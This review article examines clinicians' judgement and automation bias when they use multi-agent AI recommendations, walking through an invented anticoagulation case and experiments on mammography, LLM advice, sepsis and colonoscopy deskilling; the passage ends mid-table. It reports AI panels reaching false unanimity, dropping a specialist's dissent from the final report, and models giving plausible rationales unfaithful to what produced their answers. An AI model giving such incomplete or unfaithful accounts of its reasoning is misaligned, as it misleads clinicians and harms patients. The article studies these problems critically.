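# Clinical judgement and explainability when clinicians rely on multi-agent AI recommendations

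## How several AI agents produce one clinical recommendation

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor or nurse advice about a particular patient. Most of it has been single programs that each give one answer, such as a risk score, a warning that two drugs interact or a mark on a scan. Since about 2024, researchers have also built systems in which several AI models play the roles of medical specialists, exchange written comments on a case and return one joint recommendation. The clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Hospitals and regulators therefore have to work out how much clinicians keep using their own judgement, and what kind of explanation would help them do so.

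The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to a written instruction, or prompt. An agent is an AI model with a role and a goal that can plan steps, use tools (search a guideline database, fetch a blood result) and act on the results. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task or discuss it and combine their work into one output. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic" to describe how much a system does without human prompting and "multi-agent" to describe how its parts share out a decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) observes that what has to be tested may now be a whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions.

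These systems are modelled on the multidisciplinary team meeting, common in cancer care, where a surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist and others discuss a patient's case and agree on a plan. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) follows this model closely. A moderator agent acts as the general practitioner and grades each question as low, moderate or high in complexity. A single primary-care agent answers low-complexity questions. For moderate ones, a recruiter agent assembles specialists, who discuss the question in rounds until they agree or reach the round limit. For high-complexity questions, a series of teams write reports that build on one another. A final agent then reads the discussion or reports and gives an answer.

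Kim and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. MDAgents scored best on seven of ten benchmarks, but panels did not always score higher than a single model. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, an earlier system with a fixed panel scored 79.1%, while a single model that answered several times and took its most common answer scored 83.9%. MDAgents scored 88.7%, and the error ranges of all three overlap.

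These systems also resemble a hospital meeting less than they seem to. A human radiologist and a human oncologist trained differently and have seen different patients. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 and 2026 through 190 published hospital cases. In each run, a single model chose the specialists, wrote each specialist's opinion, cast each vote and composed the final report. Each specialty was just a name in the prompt. The researchers caution that such roles are simulated perspectives and may share the same errors.

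### One patient, step by step

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman is in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. She had been taking apixaban, which prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely, because she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. An endoscopist has treated the ulcer, and the ward has stopped the apixaban. Her doctor wants to know when to restart it and at what dose. Her creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, has risen for three days, and a nurse's note mentions that she buys ibuprofen for her knee.

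The system first parses the case, turning a messy record into something every agent can read. Aegle, the framework in *Beyond the Individual* (2026), sorts the record under the four headings of a standard clinical note (what the patient reports, what the examination finds, the assessment and the plan), and all agents work from that note. Suppose the system fills our patient's medication list from the prescribing record. The list will omit the ibuprofen, which nobody prescribed and which is recorded only in the nurse's note. Ibuprofen can damage both the stomach and the kidneys, and the patient's use of it may well be the most useful fact in the file.

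Whether a later step recovers a missing fact depends on the orchestrator, the agent or program that assigns work to the other agents and merges their answers. *Clinical Agents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an orchestrator that can go back to the case record when evidence for a hypothesis is missing, and that marks the item as unresolved if the record does not contain it. This improves on a fixed script, but a language model supplies both the list of missing evidence and the confidence score for the leading diagnosis. The system rewards the search when the list shrinks or the score rises, and it does not search for a fact that the model never lists as missing.

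The model then assigns specialist roles, such as cardiology, gastroenterology, nephrology and clinical pharmacology. Bokov and colleagues allowed up to five roles per case, and the model used all five in 82.9% of panels, so panel size is a poor indicator of how hard a case is.

Each agent then writes an opinion without seeing the others. The cardiology agent recommends restarting apixaban at full dose on day seven because of the stroke risk. Gastroenterology and pharmacology agree, provided she takes a drug to suppress stomach acid. Nephrology recommends waiting until her creatinine stops rising, because the kidneys clear part of the apixaban.

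The agents then discuss, which means the program copies text written in one role into the prompts of the others. In Bokov and colleagues' protocol, every role reads a shared draft and votes yes, or votes no with a criticism and a proposed change. A moderator agent revises the draft and the roles vote again, for up to five rounds. Our nephrology agent votes no in the first round. The moderator adds "monitor renal function" to the draft but leaves the date and dose unchanged, and the nephrology agent votes yes in the second round.

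Agents reach unanimous agreement easily. Across 3,040 runs, Bokov and colleagues recorded unanimity in 39.6% at the first vote, 84.7% by the end of the second round and 97.8% by the end of the run. Initial agreement varied greatly by model. With Qwen3.5-27B, every role voted no at first on every case, yet about 98% of the runs ended unanimously. With GPT-5.6-Sol, the roles agreed at the first vote about four times in five. Longer discussion was not associated with better reports. On a scale from 0 to 3, the mean score was 2.53 after one round, 2.42 after two and 2.44 after three or more, but this comparison pools different models and cannot show how an extra round affects a given case. A unanimous vote may therefore be a false consensus, which is agreement that does not come from agents independently checking the evidence.

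Finally, the orchestrator writes one recommendation, and how much dissent it includes depends on the design. The last agent in *AI Consilium* receives every original opinion and objection, and its structured report has a place for unresolved disagreement. In MDTeamGPT, a system that *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes, a lead physician agent summarises each round for the specialists and a separate reviewer checks the outcome for safety. For exam questions, the MDAgents-style prompts printed in *Meissa* (2026) instruct the moderator to decide the final answer by majority vote, so that answer would not reflect a lone nephrologist's dissent.

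The doctor reads something like "Restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily on day seven, continue acid suppression and monitor renal function. All four specialists agree." This leaves out the ibuprofen, nephrology's objection to the date, and the fact that all four specialists were the same model. Nobody has asked the patient whether she fears a stroke more than another bleed.

Part of this is still in the reasoning trace, the visible record of the agents' stated steps, tool calls and tool outputs. Few doctors will read it on a ward round. Bokov and colleagues counted on average between 107,000 and 133,000 tokens (fragments of words) per case, mostly text that the agents processed again at each step. Provenance, a link from each claim to the patient data or publication it is based on, would be quicker to use, but it can only cover claims in the report.

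The report will probably read well, too. Bokov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score the final reports, after tuning its instructions against six physicians' ratings. It was also one of the eight models tested, so it scored some of its own reports. It gave 90.4% of the reports full marks for coherent reasoning. For the quality of the final conclusion, which includes agreement with the published diagnosis, 62.8% of its scores were 0 or 1 out of 3. The 62.8% figure is uncertain because the automated scores on this criterion differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.67 points. No clinician used the reports to treat patients, so their effect on decisions is unknown.

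### What the clinician can lose

Professional judgement is the clinician's own weighing of evidence, uncertainty and the patient's circumstances to reach a decision they can defend. For our patient, this includes recognising that the cause of the ulcer needs to be identified and finding out which risks she would rather accept.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, despite contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which a clinician does something wrong because the system advised it, such as prescribing a full dose when the patient's chart shows failing kidneys. It also produces errors of omission, in which she fails to do something because the system raised no alarm, such as not asking about painkillers because the report lists no drug interactions. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study in which biased advice made clinicians'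 diagnoses less accurate. Xie and colleagues argue that several agents worsen the bias because their joint output carries a "veneer of consensus" that a lone clinician finds hard to challenge. This is plausible, but the argument comes from a narrative review of 21 articles, and almost all the measurements of clinicians come from single-model tools.

Other losses build up over months. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's skill through disuse, and researchers have looked for it in doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the task during training. An experienced doctor can recover some of a lost skill by practising without the system, but a trainee who never acquired it has to learn it for the first time.

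An explanation here means any account a system gives of why it produced its output. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output, not merely a plausible reason for it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen et al., 2025) reviews studies in which models gave convincing rationales that did not match the features behind their answers. With several agents, a faithful explanation must also cover how their discussion led to the answer. Suppose our report gives stroke risk as its reason for day seven. The date stayed in the recommendation because the moderator did not change it and the nephrology agent changed its vote once the draft mentioned monitoring, so the stated reason may be medically sound but incomplete.

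Even a faithful explanation may not help the doctor. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If a program draws a path through a maze, for example, anyone can check the path without knowing how the program found it. Doctors can seldom check a recommendation this way, and nothing in a patient's chart proves that day seven is right.

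### Approving, checking and reasoning

How much the doctor has to do depends partly on what the system may do. Ye and colleagues divide medical language models into four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system may do | For our patient |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explain medicine in general terms | Describe what apixaban is |
| L1 | Extract and summarise data | List her drugs and creatinine results |
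| L2 | Recommend, but take no action | Advise a restart on day seven |
| L3 | Plan, use tools and draft actions under supervision | Write the prescription and queue it for signature |

The number of agents does not determine the level, since a single model can work at L3 and a panel of ten agents at L2. At L2 the doctor must write the order herself, including the dose, which adds work and, as Ye and colleagues note, a risk of copying errors. At L3 she only has to release the order.

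L3 relies on a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review, change or approve the AI's output before it takes effect. This can involve very different amounts of work. Our doctor might read the output, see nothing absurd and sign her approval. She might check its evidence by opening the laboratory results and asking why a full dose suits a patient whose creatinine is rising. That would expose the weak point in the dose, but she could verify every claim in the report and still miss the ibuprofen, because none of the claims mention it. Or she might reason independently, reading the notes, talking to the patient and settling on a plan before she compares it with the panel's. Some interfaces require this by asking for the clinician's own answer first, a form of cognitive forcing (any design that makes the user think before accepting advice). Her signature looks the same in all these cases,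 so a hospital can't tell from signatures alone which kind of review took place.

### Reliance and joint accuracy

Researchers usually study reliance with one human and one source of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. These definitions also apply to a panel of agents, because the panel gives the clinician a single recommendation.

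| | AI advice is right | AI advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician rejects | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

How often people follow the advice is a poor summary of this table. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. They are right every time if they override exactly its mistakes, but in only one third of cases if they override only correct advice. Agreement with the AI also doesn't show reliance, since a doctor may have already reached the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only where the person's first answer and the advice differ, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise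 counts the cases in which the person follows the AI against their own answer.

A simple formula gives the accuracy of the clinician and the AI together:

Joint accuracy = a[r + (1 − r)c1] + (1 − a)(1 − w)c0

Here a is the AI's accuracy, r is the chance that the clinician accepts right advice, and w is the chance that she accepts wrong advice. Rejecting advice means setting it aside and working the case out alone. Her accuracy when she does this is c1 if the advice was right and c0 if it was wrong. The first term covers cases in which the AI is right, where she can decide correctly by accepting the advice or by rejecting it and still reaching the correct answer. The second covers cases in which the AI is wrong, where she decides correctly only if she rejects the advice and then gets the case right.

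In this hypothetical example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the clinician, working alone, is right 80% of the time, so a = 0.9 and c1 = c0 = 0.8.

- If she accepts everything, r and w are both 1 and joint accuracy is 0.90, the AI's own.
- If she rejects half of the wrong advice and none of the right, it is 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.94.
- If she also rejects a tenth of the right advice, it is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) + 0.04 = 0.922.

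A clinician who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it, provided she rejects mostly its mistakes. If she catches half of the wrong advice, she can reject about 22% of the right advice before their combined accuracy falls back to the AI's own 0.90.

Joint accuracy is sensitive to the clinician's accuracy after she rejects right advice (c1) and after she rejects wrong advice (c0). Cases the AI gets wrong may also be hard for her, and then c0 is lower than her usual accuracy. When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting right advice always gives a wrong answer and rejecting wrong advice always gives a right one. In that case c1 is 0 and c0 is 1, and joint accuracy in the last example falls to 0.86. Deskilling can also lower c1 and c0. If her accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while she accepts and rejects advice at the same rates, joint accuracy falls from 0.922 to 0.894,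 and the patient would do slightly better if she accepted every recommendation.

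## What clinicians do when the AI advice is wrong

In ordinary practice nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong, so it is hard to measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice. Researchers therefore usually take cases with a known answer, attach wrong advice to some of them, and count how often clinicians also get those cases wrong. These experiments have used a single source of advice, not a panel of agents, and mostly written cases or stored images.

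### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). They gave each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps decide the next step, such as another routine screen or a biopsy. They were also shown a suggested category for each mammogram. They believed these suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

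The table adds the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and the years of experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Readers | Number | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
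| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even radiologists with 15 years of practice, of whom there were only five, got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI had labelled them wrongly. Suggestions that were too high affected inexperienced readers most. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

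The opening run of correct advice gave the readers a misleading reason to trust the tool. After that run, the tool was wrong 30% of the time, and a tool with that error rate would get its first ten suggestions right only about 3% of the time. A radiologist who decided after ten mammograms that the AI was reliable was reasoning sensibly from what she had seen, so it seems a little harsh to blame all her later errors on bias.

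Every reader had the opening run, so how much it contributed is unknown. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes another study in which researchers varied whether physicians saw correct or incorrect suggestions first, and the order made no difference to what they accepted afterwards. Still, a similar situation can arise in hospitals. Radiologist Dr. Clauser told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system might miss a change in its performance after a software update.

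With a simulated tool, researchers can choose which images the tool gets wrong, whereas a real AI's errors may cluster on the images that are hardest for everyone. A high error rate also makes the experiment feasible, because if the tool were wrong once in 100 mammograms, each radiologist would have had to read about 1,200 of them to see 12 errors.

For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much harm a real tool does. The percentages in the table imply that inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of the 40 test mammograms and very experienced readers on about 71%. A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70%. If the tool had been wrong on one mammogram in 20 and the readers had behaved in the same way, the inexperienced ones would have been right on about 77%. But they might have behaved differently, because people who rarely meet an error have less reason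 to look for one. A better tool could therefore make each remaining error harder to catch.

Dratsch and colleagues also compared readings with correct and incorrect AI suggestions, rather than readings with and without AI. Some of the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% may therefore come from the benefit of correct suggestions, and the rest from the harm of incorrect ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, has a related problem because it counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, though a resident can make the same mistake without the suggestion.

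*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without AI and 23.3% when they saw the AI's mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. The false marks misled the less experienced readers, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

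In a newer mammography experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists also read 200 examinations first without AI advice. They then read the same examinations with AI advice, after the researchers had shifted 30% of its recommendations by one category. These errors are closer to those a working system might make, and the radiologists still followed some of them.

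### Errors planted in a language model's advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and everyone could also use conventional resources. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

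Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its reasoning on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

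These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed-advice group saw errors in only three. If the advice on the other three did no harm, the loss on the three with errors was about twice as large, roughly 28 points. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now an old model, but its age matters less here than in a test of its accuracy, because the researchers supplied the errors themselves.

A more important limitation is that no group worked without AI. The control group had good advice, so we can't tell from the trial whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice would have. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of the field, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from simulated reading experiments and from trials without the necessary comparator as sources of hypotheses, which seems fair. There is good evidence that physicians followed some of the errors, but not of the net effect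 of giving them such a tool.

### Right and wrong advice in the same experiment

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals by Kücking and colleagues, wrong AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline. Correct ones raised the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten". This presumably means the odds, since a probability can't rise tenfold unless it starts at 10% or less. If so, a professional who was right half the time unaided would be right about 91% of the time with correct advice. The same willingness to follow the AI could produce both results, so measuring only the harm would give a distorted picture.

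Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted both kinds of change. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw CORA's response and could change their own. CORA is a single agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model from 2025. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

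In 171 of those decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 (64.3%). In another 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%) and gave it up in 17 (35.4%). So when CORA contradicted them, physicians took right advice at nearly twice the rate they took wrong advice. This suggests some ability to tell the two apart, but much less than one would like. Much of the gain came from CORA being right more often than the physicians were.

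The errors in a trial of sepsis treatment came from the model itself. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a purpose-built model that compares a patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted risk of death. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case.

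The researchers then gave six complex written cases to 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice (a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few to avoid) and handled one randomly chosen case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions without advice and in 56.3% when they saw a single recommendation. Always following that recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment in 31.8% of decisions.

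Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that exact treatment 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as slightly more fluid or a lower dose of vasopressor, and these neighbouring treatments were often the good ones. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". A few participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

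This is the best evidence against the idea that clinicians either accept advice whole or reject it, but physicians using any of the three formats did not do significantly better than unaided physicians. The 56.3% was significantly higher only than the 42.9% among physicians who saw treatments to avoid. Clinicians can also adapt wrong advice only if a better answer is close to it. For our patient with the bleeding ulcer, a full dose of apixaban on day seven has obvious alternatives, such as a later date. A wrong diagnosis may have no such alternative, and adjusting the dose would not lead the doctor to the ibuprofen.

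### Why clinicians accept wrong advice

The experiments show that clinicians follow wrong advice, but they show less clearly why. One long-standing explanation is that clinicians stop looking for other answers once the screen gives them one. A doctor who reads "atrial fibrillation" at the top of an electrocardiogram, for example, may never examine the tracing herself. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, quotes work on aviation by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information". It also cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary anticoagulants and heart rhythm drugs.

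RSNA notes that the average time per mammogram fell during the Dratsch experiment, for both inexperienced and experienced readers. They may have been searching less, but the drop doesn't prove it, because people also get faster with practice.

Fluent wording could make things worse if clinicians take a well-written paragraph as a sign that the advice is reliable. NEJM Clinician calls this the "fluency trap". Fluency can't be the full explanation, since the mammography readers followed a category given without any prose. Some doctors also appear to resist the trap. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which explanations of wrong answers were associated with a fall of about 21% in non-physicians' diagnostic accuracy, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. This conflicts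 with the result of Qazi and colleagues, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which feature explains the conflict.

Checking also takes effort. Liu and colleagues cite a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera which found that automation bias increases as advice becomes harder to verify. Our doctor can look up a creatinine result in seconds. To check whether day seven is a sensible date, she has to read studies of patients who resemble hers, if there are any, and she may be tempted to assume that the system has already done so. Checking an explanation can evidently either help or mislead. Chanda and colleagues' physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

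*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* adds high workload, complex tasks and time limits to the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Time pressure is a plausible cause but not a necessary one. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, longer than many ward doctors get, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Sivaraman and colleagues' physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case and improved on poor recommendations. Neither team varied the time available, so these trials can't measure its effect.

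The evidence is firmer that inexperience matters, since less experienced readers did worse with wrong advice in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments. A clinician who is unsure of her own reading has more reason to defer to the AI, but she is also less able to recognise when she shouldn't. A course on AI does not replace clinical experience, because a doctor can know that language models make mistakes in general and still fail to spot a particular one.

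In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised a mammogram reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were split fairly evenly among the AI drawing attention to something they had missed, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Changing the category can involve another look at the image, while a change in confidence alone may be little more than reassurance.

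Some of what researchers measure as automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice, whether from a machine or a person. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians received diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled them under both labels, and it misled the non-radiologists more. However, the researchers point out that doctors usually review a case themselves before consulting a colleague, and then discuss it. A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming her own opinion skips that independent review.

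### Rejecting right advice

Clinicians also reject advice they should have taken, and this can harm patients just as much. Even in the Dratsch experiment, readers chose a different category in about a fifth of the cases where the AI suggested the correct one. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians failed to adopt a right answer from CORA 61 times, while they abandoned their own right answer for a wrong one 17 times. The counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians, who scored 82.6%, would have done better by copying it every time.

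A trial of an older model gives similar evidence. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources alone. Sánchez reports that physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Stubbornness may not explain all of the gap between physicians using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone, because a physician who asks the model the wrong question may never see the advice that would have helped.

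Copying the AI looks like a good policy in these two studies, but in the sepsis trial it would have produced an optimal treatment less than a third of the time. To decide whether to copy a system's advice, a clinician needs to know how it performs on patients like the one she is treating, not just its average accuracy. The sepsis model was weakest in some of the complex cases where doctors might most want help.

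AI has large, well-established benefits in some routine tasks. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when using AI and 40.4% without it. Both trials measured what doctors and AI found together in real patients. Automation bias may have occurred in both, but any harm it caused was smaller than the benefit.

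### One adviser or several

None of these experiments tested what happens when several AI agents agree on a wrong answer. Such agreement could matter a good deal. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If four such advisers work independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), or about 99.6%. If all four are the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 80%. A clinician who mistakes the second situation for the first would seem to have a very good reason not to check the answer.

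A fairly simple trial could measure how apparent consensus affects clinicians' acceptance of wrong advice. One group of clinicians would see a wrong recommendation from a single agent, and another would see the same recommendation with a line saying that all four specialists agree. The effect would be the difference in acceptance between the two groups.

The nearest experiment is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a late-2025 model, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated that rating by averaging the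 judgements of three language models from different families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Several models were thus useful as a check on the recommendation, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both. The physicians saw only a score summarising the three models' assessments of a diagnosis, not arguments for it from each model. The researchers planted the errors, so the three models had a fair chance of detecting them, but an error that all three shared would have received a high rating.

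## Loss of unaided skill after AI colonoscopy

Clinicians lose skill more slowly than they can start following wrong AI advice, and the loss shows only when they work without the system. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a flexible camera to find and remove precancerous bowel growths called adenomas. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The tool was a single image-recognition system, with no language model or multiple agents.

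### What the Polish study compared

The tool, Olympus's ENDO-AID, analyses the camera's picture during the examination. It draws a box around anything that looks like a growth, as Rosenbluth explains in the Spanish-language news article *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. Nobody knows how many adenomas each patient has, so the rate doesn't directly measure how many a doctor missed. But if two doctors see similar patients, the one with the higher rate is probably missing fewer adenomas. Earlier research also links higher rates to fewer later cancers.

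The four centres were taking part in a randomised trial that assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without AI by date. The processor switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues used the records to compare unaided examinations from about three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

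Clinicians found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and in 145 of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination to 0.063. These numbers are small, but they suggest that any additional growths missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

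### Other explanations for the fall

The trial randomised which days used AI, but the comparison between the months before and after was not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients with symptoms or earlier findings from their waiting lists, and these diagnostic examinations rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382. Rosenbluth notes that busier doctors may have paid less attention to each patient. That is possible, but the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than 74%, because the count leaves out the screening examinations they no longer did. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

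The mix of patients may have changed too. People who had been waiting longer, perhaps because their cases were less urgent, may have had fewer adenomas. The later group included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

In the later period, doctors using the AI tool found an adenoma in 25.3% of 734 patients. This is below their unaided rate before the tool arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such tools raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points on average. If the doctors had lost some skill and the mix of patients had not changed, one would expect the tool to make up most of the loss. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both the aided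 and unaided rates would be low, as they were. However, both rates could also be low because the doctors had become less attentive with or without the tool, so these results do not establish which explanation is correct.

In the later period, AI seems to add 2.9 points only because the unaided rate had fallen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, by comparing AI-assisted colonoscopy with the unaided work of doctors who had already become worse at it from using AI.

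The fall was also very uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that could easily be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

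The fall is well documented, but the evidence that AI caused it is much weaker. The study had no comparison group of Polish centres that lost their screening patients in the same month but never received the tool. Sánchez, whose search found no other direct evidence of deskilling, lists season, case mix and longer-term trends as remaining explanations.

### Later studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across all three periods. The AI was GI Genius, a similar tool from another manufacturer. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 earlier colonoscopies.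 The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian and Polish rates are not directly comparable.

| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
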